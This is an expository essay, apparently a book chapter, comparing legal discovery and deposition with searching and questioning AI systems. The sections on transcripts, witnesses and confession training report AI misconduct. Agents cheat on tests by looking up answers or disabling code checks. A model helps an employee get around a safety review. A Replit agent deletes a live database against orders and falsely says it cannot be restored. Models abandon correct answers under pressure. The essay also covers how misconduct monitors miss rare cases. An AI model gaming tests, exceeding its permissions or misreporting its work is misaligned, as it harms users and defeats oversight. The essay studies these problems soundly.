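The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident. People who wrote about it critically called it an "accident", but those who might be to blame tended to write "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and one set of minutes opened with "We all know why we're here". General Motors later trained its employees to avoid words like "defect", but these writers seem to have avoided such words without training. In another search, Blair and Maron found a single device under five different names and stopped after a 40-hour week because they had run out of time.

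Adding required words to a search shortens the list of results but also excludes relevant documents. The searcher has to think of each word, and the document has to contain it. If each of these has a 70% chance, a search that requires five words finds 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron use this calculation, which treats the words as independent. Documents about the same subject tend to share several words, so the real loss is probably smaller.

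The lawyers did not notice what was missing because most of what they saw was relevant. Salton (1986), a pioneer of computer search, replied that the system might have done better if it had weighted search terms more sensibly, but he accepted that the system was typical of those then in use. The experiment covered only one lawsuit, and few people have repeated it, partly because it took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

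### Technology-assisted review

Since the late 2000s, lawyers have increasingly used technology-assisted review, in which people label some documents and a program uses the labels to find similar ones. A typical process has six parts.

1. **Seed set.** Reviewers label a starting set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. In the version described by Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, a short query or a single relevant document is enough.
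2. **Classifier.** The program learns which words distinguish the two groups. In the insurer's files, "discharge" and "target" might raise a document's score and "parking" might lower it.
3. **Ranking.** The program scores every unread document and puts the highest scores first.
4. **Continuous active learning.** Reviewers read from the top of the list, and the program uses each decision to update the ranking. Once a reviewer marks an e-mail about an "unfortunate situation" as relevant, other documents with that phrase move up, although nobody thought to search for it.
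5. **Stopping rule.** Reviewers stop when new batches contain hardly any relevant documents.
6. **Validation sample.** Reviewers read a random sample of the documents left behind to estimate elusion, and from that recall.

The validation sample often gives only a rough estimate of recall. In the example above, a sample of 1,500 documents from the discarded pile would contain about six relevant ones. A count that small could by chance be anywhere from about two to thirteen, so the true recall could be as low as 41% or as high as 80%. A court that wants a more precise figure has to order a much larger sample.

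The best-known evidence for the method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST, where research teams compete on the same search tasks. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared two teams' 2009 results with manual review by the conference's official assessors. The teams did better on recall, precision and F1, a score that is high only when both recall and precision are high. They searched 569,034 e-mails, of which 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant, depending on the task. Their results ranged from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* quotes the finding that people had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average.

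The result calls for caution because the comparison used two successful teams, one of them from Cormack's own university. It shows what the method can do when skilled people use it. The assessors may also have been less careful than a law firm's reviewers working on a real case.

Reviewers also disagree about which documents are relevant. One measure of their agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 100 documents and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. In studies of professional reviewers, overlap has ranged from about 0.16 to 0.35. A recall of 80% therefore means finding 80% of the documents that one particular person would call relevant. Grossman and Cormack attributed most of the disagreement to mistakes, and according to JD Supra, they considered only 4% of the missed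 documents open to argument.

CloudNine, a company that sells document-review software, quotes TREC's organizers as concluding that several teams' recall from 2008 to 2011 was about as high as existing methods could reasonably measure. In a 2016 TREC evaluation, a fully automatic method scored 0.71 at the point where recall and precision are equal, and two efforts in which people helped choose documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) later examined whether other differences between the efforts had confounded this comparison.

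Courts accepted the method fairly quickly. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Judge Andrew Peck wrote that lawyers should seriously consider it in cases with a lot of data. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* records that he cited their article and described the goal as higher recall and precision than another review method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Another New York ruling, *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, approved the method in 2015. Courts in England and Wales have also encouraged it, according to the Law Gazette. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) notes that many lawyers still check for privileged documents by hand because the software has been worse at finding them.

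### Language models as document reviewers

A language model can start without labelled examples. A lawyer describes in ordinary words what counts as relevant, and the model reads and labels each document. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) found no court ruling declaring this a reasonable way to decide which documents to hand over.

In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published a test on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes how the test compared two products from the software company Relativity, a generative AI tool and an older learning tool whose results went to a 24-person review team. The standard was deliberately difficult. Redgrave LLP explains that a document had to contain evidence about legal compliance, and that mentioning opioids or drug promotion was not enough.

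An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. The AI tool had found 64 of these (87.7% recall) and the older process 47 (64.4%). But the AI tool also wrongly selected 160 documents in the sample, compared with 73 for the older process, so its precision was lower (28.6% against 39.2%).

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and argued that the comparison was unfair because contract lawyers had removed documents from the older tool's selection but not from the AI tool's.

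| Who made the final decision | Recall of the AI tool | Recall of the older tool |
|---|---|---|
| As published: software for the AI tool, lawyers for the older one | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Software for both | 88% | 97.2% |
| Lawyers for both | 59.5% | 64% |

The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any tool whose results they checked would have scored badly. Much of the published gap therefore came from a disagreement about relevance. But the older tool's 97.2% recall is less impressive than it looks, because the tool put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for reading, and selecting three quarters of an archive will usually achieve high recall. Cormack and Grossman accept that courts would probably consider a review on that scale too expensive.

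They also tested their own learning method, using the contract lawyers' decisions on only 2,000 documents. It roughly matched the AI tool and ran in eight seconds, after less than an hour of preparation. They have an interest in their method, as Relativity does in its product. The test covered only one dispute, which was heavily publicized, so the language model's training data may have included a good deal about it.

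The cost of the AI tool is hard to judge. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% reduction in review hours, but the company would not tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges customers who exceed their allowance. Dollar figures are available for a simpler task, checking law firms' invoices. Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), who work for the legal software company Onit, report in *Better Bill GPT* that language models achieved F-scores of up to 81% on individual charges, compared with 43% for the best group of people, and reduced the cost per invoice from $4.27 to a few cents.

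Tests on other material show that models can miss a lot. *SESR-Eval* (2025) had models screen research papers by title and abstract. A lenient threshold gave 100% recall and 12% precision, while a strict one raised precision to 50% but cut recall to 23%. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal case files and found that models left out more as the files grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 64% of the expected points for the shortest files and 48% for the longest, though its precision rose slightly. Newer models probably do better, but readers would have trouble noticing omissions because the rest of the summary may be correct.

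### Searching AI transcripts

Keyword searches also miss a lot in AI transcripts. To find out how often AI agents had refused a cybersecurity task, Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed clear refusals that used other words. They then gave a language model written definitions of four kinds of response and compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts. Its F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and one person supplied all the correct answers.

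An investigator who does not know what to look for can have a model group the transcripts first. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses for this. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model titles the groups and arranges them into broader categories. Anthropic's staff can then look through the categories without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

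The system revealed a network of accounts all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reader checking them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The system also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's existing filters, which had flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

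To measure the system's errors, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are likely to be messier. The method also depends on recurring patterns, and the researchers warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 test runs of AI agents and had language models search the logs of some of them for particular kinds of behaviour. They found agents that looked up a test's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that one agent's instructions contained questions from the test, which made its results worthless. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which measures precision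 (the share of flags that were correct) but not how many bad runs the models missed. A reader satisfied with the flagged logs could therefore wrongly believe, as Blair and Maron's lawyers did, that the search had found most of the relevant records.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2025), had three different models read each transcript and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent had cheated. It counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked every successful cheat it reported. On one set of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by cheating, for example by switching off a check in the code instead of fixing the fault. CAISI found far more failed attempts to cheat than successful ones, and warned that its reviewers might have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's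 safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has since found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity tests, depending on the model.

### Ten bad transcripts in ten million

Cheating is common enough in these tests that a search for it finds many true cases, but serious misconduct in ordinary use may be far rarer. Suppose 10 out of 10 million transcripts show an agent doing something terrible, and a model wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

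- False flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- True flags: at most 10
- Precision: at most 10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

At Clio's price, having a model read all 10 million records would cost about $4,900. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flagged record, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year. The false alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million for half of the flags to be correct.

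The same model would look excellent in a test where half of the transcripts were bad, with a precision of 99.9% if it found every bad one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that a monitor's F1 score on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance in use. It recommends setting the threshold based on how many flags people have time to check.

Recall is even harder to measure. If the model missed all 10 bad transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Investigators can add artificial bad transcripts and count how many the model catches, but real misconduct may look different.

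SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI used a monitoring system to read tens of millions of its coding agents' runs inside the company over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, so people could check them all. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is useful evidence about recall, but only for behaviour that people notice, since a problem that both the employees and the monitor missed would not be counted.

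The family's lawyer can find the relevant record more easily, because she knows the patient's name and the date of the decision and can ask for that file. A regulator who suspects that the agent has made similar decisions about other patients, but doesn't know who they are, will have more trouble finding such rare events.

### When one AI system reads another's records

A second check can remove many false flags. If it rejected 99% of the 10,000 and kept all the true ones, about 100 would remain. But this works only if the second reader makes different mistakes from the first, and two language models may well make the same ones. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. If the insurer's agent and the model that reviews it come from the same developer, the reviewer may accept reasoning that an outsider would question. Using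 three different models, as CAISI did, reduces this risk, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

Models also make mistakes that a human reviewer rarely would. Some start doing the task described in the transcript instead of assessing the transcript, and some report content that is not there. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring the model to cite the exact passage, so that a person can check it quickly. This catches invented evidence but not passages the model overlooked.

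The investigator's choices affect the result too. One test of AI agents described in *Transect* (2026) produced almost 13 million tokens, so the people running it had to rely on models to interpret much of the text. They could choose the model, the definitions and the threshold for a flag, and these choices can change the rate of misconduct found in the same logs. *Transect* warns that this freedom makes such findings hard to reproduce.

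Other researchers can check such choices if they have the logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so anyone can repeat the search with another model or a stricter definition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings about their own systems rest on conversations that outsiders cannot read. In a lawsuit, the family's lawyer could ask the judge to order a random sample of what the insurer's software had set aside. Readers of a company's published monitoring figures generally have no right to request such a sample.

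## Questioning a witness and questioning a model

Suppose the family's lawyer has found the e-mail about the insurer's cost target. It proves that the target existed, but not that it affected the decision about this patient. If a committee refused to pay for the patient's stay, the lawyer can question its five members under oath. If an AI agent refused, the lawyer can question the model or have an expert rerun it on the same file.

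### How a deposition works

The witness first swears to tell the truth. Lying about something that matters to the case is perjury, punishable by up to five years in federal prison. In US federal civil cases, each side can normally question up to ten witnesses for up to seven hours each. The witness's lawyer may object to a question, but the witness generally still has to answer unless the answer is privileged.

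A good questioner often holds a document back until the witness has committed to an answer. She asks the committee's chairman whether cost came up, for example, before she shows him the e-mail. In 1998, government lawyers in the antitrust case against Microsoft questioned Bill Gates on film. He repeatedly said he did not recall things and argued about the meaning of ordinary words such as "concerned". The lawyers contradicted many of his denials with e-mails he had sent or received, and the judge laughed when they played the recording in court.

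The lawyer can also question the five members one at a time and compare their accounts. If all five describe the same remark, and no document mentions it, somebody probably said it. Comparing accounts works less well if the members have rehearsed. The insurer's lawyers will usually have prepared all of them, and under the federal rules one witness may sit in on another's deposition unless a judge forbids it.

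Each member might know only a small part of the story. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(b)(6) therefore lets the lawyer question the company itself. She lists her topics, and the company must name someone to speak for it and prepare that person with whatever it knows or can reasonably find out. A court can sanction the company if its spokesperson arrives unprepared. The rule would also help in the agent version of the case, because the insurer would have to send someone prepared to say which model it used and who wrote the model's instructions. But the company can choose a careful speaker who had no part in the decision.

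A witness under oath can still give misleading answers. At a bankruptcy hearing in the 1960s, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own former account. In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction, reasoning that his answer was literally true and that the lawyer should have asked again.

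### What witnesses get wrong

People are poor at telling from a witness's manner whether he is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants, who judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. If half of all statements were lies, a statement that a listener called a lie would be one only about 55% of the time.

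Most of these participants watched strangers and had no evidence to compare with what they heard. A lawyer with documents can do better. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) had Swedish police trainees interview students, some of whom had taken part in a mock theft. Trainees who were taught to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given an account judged 85% of cases correctly, compared with 56% for the others. This was one experiment with a staged crime, but it suggests that depositions work mainly by testing statements against records.

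Honest witnesses make mistakes too, and the wording of a question can cause them. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash and asked how fast the cars were going. A week later, 16 of the 50 students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other remembered broken glass that was not in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 asked about cars that "hit" each other.

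Reasons are harder to recall accurately than events. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as liking the woman's earrings.

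Both findings have critics. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers may have looked from left to right and favoured the latest pair that seemed good enough. In that case, position affected the choice only indirectly, and "it seemed better" was a fair answer. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but first helped some participants recall step by step how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for those without such help, so careful questioning can recover some of how a person made a choice. A committee member deciding about a patient has more reason to pay attention than somebody choosing between two photographs, but a member who swears that cost played no part may still be sincerely mistaken.

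### Running the same decision again

An expert who reruns the agent can also change one fact, such as the cost target, and repeat the test as often as the budget allows, which a lawyer cannot do with a committee.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation. An AI investigator picks out an odd response from another model, guesses at causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and reruns the model. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 runs that a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 run of 30. In another case, a model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the model's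 instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

The same method could help the patient's family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert runs the insurer's agent on her file 100 times with the cost target in its instructions and 100 times without. It refuses to pay in 90 runs with the target and in 20 without. At most 20 of the 90 refusals would then have happened anyway, so the share due to the target is at least

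(90 − 20) / 90 ≈ 0.78.

That would meet the usual civil standard of proof on this point. The experiment answers a question about a single decision that even honest committee members might be unable to answer.

Reruns test only the causes that somebody thinks of, and an edit can change two things at once. Some outputs also shift for no apparent reason, as in a story Karvonen and colleagues mention, whose heroine changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial rewording. They treat the measured results as facts but not the investigator's explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong. An insurer that ran the tests itself could also publish only the edits that made no difference.

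The model may also be gone, because developers often replace and withdraw models within a year or two, and lawsuits can take longer. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the promise does not give litigants the right to use them.

### Why a model makes an odd witness

It is easier to ask the agent why it refused. The lawyer can ask a thousand copies the same question, each starting from the same point and unable to confer with the others. If the copies give different reasons, most of them must be wrong or incomplete. Agreement proves less, because the copies share the same weights and may all make the same mistake, whereas five committee members who agree at least have separate memories.

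A model can't be fined or jailed for lying, so an oath would only add a sentence to its prompt. A model questioned a month later also has no record of the patient unless the insurer's software saved the earlier conversation and supplies it again. The lawyer can paste in the log, but the model then has to interpret it much as a stranger would.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) answered models' correct statements with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models are probably less likely to back down, but leading questions are still risky. An investigator could ask half of the model's copies to confirm that the cost target mattered and the other half to confirm that it did not. If both halves agree with the questioner, the investigator can't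 rely on their answers.

Questioning a model can go wrong outside a laboratory too. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function himself, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced new safeguards.

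The agent also said it had "panicked". Many news reports repeated this, but nobody could check it. A person might say the same after such a mistake, and models learn from a great deal of text written by people. The agent's claim about restoring the data was just as fluent, but when Lemkin tried the function instead of asking more questions, he found that the claim was false.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

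To test whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers need to know what the activations contain. In experiments Anthropic published in October 2025, researchers solved this problem by inserting known content into the activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Ask the model to tell about a word such as "dust" and record its activations. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern that stands for dust.
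2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its processing, and ask whether it notices one. Add the dust pattern to its activations while it answers.
3. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly, and notices it before using the word itself. Otherwise, the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests raised many false alarms, as did models not yet trained to be assistants.

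A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence that a concept had been injected, but a "no" was nearly worthless. If researchers inject a concept in half of the trials and the model misses 80% of the injections, a concept is present in about 44% of the trials where it reports nothing. Once, when researchers injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey thinks even the successful reports may have included invented details, such as how the thought felt.

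Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When they also planted the bread pattern in the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activations to some extent before claiming its words as its own. Someone able to alter those activations can therefore make the model accept words as intentional that it would otherwise call accidental.

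Later studies of open-weight models confirmed the basic effect but showed it to be more complicated. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could notice an injection without being able to identify it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A witness with the same limitation might correctly sense that something had influenced her but name the wrong thing.

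Training also affects what a model reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma3-27B before and after removing the part of its activations that drives refusals. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%, probably because training the model to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) produced a similar change just by giving a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's answers about itself therefore depend partly on how its developer trained it and how the investigator phrased the question.

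All these experiments test whether a model can notice a single planted idea. Explaining why an agent stopped paying for a patient's care is much harder, and success with "dust" is little evidence that a model could do it.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A witness is useful partly because she knows things about her own conduct that nobody else does. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have similar private information about themselves. They trained models to predict their own answers to short questions, and found that a model predicted its answers better than a second model trained on the same record of those answers did. This suggests that models have some private information, but later work has given mixed results.

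*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage of this kind. In its tests, a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest comparison, covering nine tests of behaviour and 12 model configurations. In one test, they measured how often a model gave up correct answers under pressure in each school subject, then asked the model to predict those rates. The table shows the correlation between various predictions and the model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

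| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models' answers to questions about themselves mostly reflected general knowledge about AI systems. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

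The average of other models predicts a model's behavior well where models behave alike. It failed in one test of agents that had to follow a company's policies, where models differed widely. The models' predictions of their own behavior were weak there too, with a correlation of 0.11 even when they saw the test questions. Part of the poor result may be because agent tasks are hard to predict from their opening. The insurer's agent does this kind of work, so neither its own account nor the habits of similar models would help much in predicting its behavior.

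These studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would do something, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* looked at explanations of particular answers, which is closer to what a lawyer wants from a witness. Self-reports can improve without training in self-reporting. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices based on randomly generated preferences, then asked them about those preferences. Small models soon chose well but could not describe their preferences accurately, so good choices do not show that a model can explain them. A larger model began to describe its preferences accurately late in training, when its choices were already good.

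### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way of training a model to report its own misconduct. After its normal answer, the model writes a separate confession that lists the instructions it had to follow and states whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the answer's score, so a model that cheated on a task can admit it without being penalized. Prosecutors do something similar when they promise not to use a witness's testimony against her.

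OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its misbehaviour. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases and hid 44% of its misconduct, the rate would also be 4.4%. OpenAI reported that confessing was already common before the training, which improved it modestly. A model also cannot confess a mistake it has not recognized, such as a false statement it treats as true.

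*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work. The paper proposes training a small add-on to the weights to do the honest reporting instead, and keeping it switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

Add-ons of this kind can produce false confessions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested two of them on models with planted habits and on one with none. The newer method produced correct reports 66% of the time on average, and the older one 39%. The older method always reported one planted habit involving French and never reported another very similar one. Its wrong reports on the model with no planted habit usually described a habit that didn't exist. A company could also train a model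 not to confess, and an outsider would have trouble telling its reassuring answers from those of a model with nothing to confess.

### Machine statements in court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The rule covers statements by people, so in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) a federal appeals court held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth had automatically placed on a map were not hearsay. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

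Courts instead ask whether the output is authentic. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party show this by describing a process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording mixes up authenticity and reliability. The difference matters for the insurer's agent because a log can be an authentic record of the agent's explanation even if the explanation is false.

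Proposed Rule 707 is meant to ensure that AI evidence is reliable. Rule 702 already requires sound data and methods when an expert witness relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when the person presenting the output only ran the system. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, with exceptions for unusual cases.

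The draft has stalled. The Advisory Committee chose in May to keep studying it, and its parent body agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the committee met again in October, it opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

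Critics of the proposal doubt there is a problem to solve. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness said he had found no case of anyone trying to introduce generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

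Even if it took effect, Rule 707 might not cover the agent's answer to the lawyer's question, because the rule applies only to output that resembles expert testimony. A committee member who explained his vote would be an ordinary witness to his own reasons, not an expert. The family might not need the agent's explanation anyway, because the insurer will probably be responsible for the denial letter no matter who wrote it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. To show why the agent refused, the family could call the expert who reran it. She would testify under Rule 702, and the insurer's lawyers could cross-examine her about every edit she made.

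## Organizational decisions that no document or person explains

Even if the insurer handed over every e-mail and all five committee members answered candidly, the patient's family might still not learn why the payments stopped. People are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. It may also be that no one ever knew the full reason, because several people each contributed to the decision and no one put their contributions together. In that case, wider discovery and tougher questioning cannot uncover it.

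### Ten years without a recall

Anton Valukas had about as much access to General Motors as any investigator gets. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the US Senate that his law firm had collected more than 41 million documents and interviewed witnesses. He could not find some of what he was looking for because there were no notes from important meetings, but the surviving records cover a good deal.

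GM's ignition switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock it out of "Run" and stall the car. One engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes how GM responded to the stalling. In February 2005 it told dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. In March, engineers showed a review committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

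Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, quote Valukas's finding that engineers rejected various fixes because there was "no acceptable business case". GM employees told him that cost should play no part in safety decisions. But these engineers had classed stalling as a customer inconvenience because they did not realize it also disabled the airbags.

In 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch but kept the old part number. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes what followed. John Sprague, an engineer who helped defend GM in lawsuits, noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered if somebody had changed the switch. DeGiorgio denied it, and later said under oath that he did not remember authorizing the change. A crash report in GM's files since 2007 could have explained the failures, but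 no engineer investigating them reported seeing it until 2014. In 2013 an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and compared them, and GM recalled the cars ten months later.

At a June 2014 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), members of Congress asked about two habits described in Valukas's report. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his remark that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", none of which led him to a decision-maker.

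DeGiorgio decided to approve the switch and later to change it. Somebody would also have had to authorize a recall, but the cars could go ten years without one and nobody had to authorize that.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and he also rejected blaming everyone equally. He proposed asking what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

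His approach works better for assigning blame than for finding a reason. At the insurer, an analyst might calculate the average length of a clinic stay, a manager might turn that average into a target, and a nurse might summarize the patient's file on one page. The committee then compares the page with the target. All of them can explain what they did, but none of them decided that this patient could manage at home.

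The people who contribute to an outcome may also work for different organizations. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) found that the federal road-safety regulator had also missed opportunities to identify the defect.

### Problems that drift from meeting to meeting

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) argues that in organizations with unclear goals, poorly understood methods and people who come and go, which problem gets attached to which decision is partly an accident of timing. Its main example is universities. It compares a decision to a garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have at the time.

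They tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each simulated organization had ten people, ten choices to make and twenty problems, and it ran for twenty periods. In every period, three rules applied:

1. Each problem attaches to the choice that seems closest to completion, among those open to it.
2. Each person works on the choice closest to completion, among those he may take part in.
3. The organization makes a choice once people have put in enough work to deal with every problem attached to it at that moment.

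People can make a choice by solving the problems attached to it, which Cohen and colleagues call resolution. They can also make it before any problem attaches to it (oversight) or after its problems have moved to another choice (flight).

Suppose the insurer's managers cannot agree on a new contract with a group of clinics, because a doctor keeps bringing up how many of the clinics' patients go home too early. After three meetings, the company starts a review of its appeals process, and the doctor takes her complaint there instead. The managers approve the contract at their next meeting. No argument defeated the doctor's objection, so an outsider who looks for one in the minutes will not find it.

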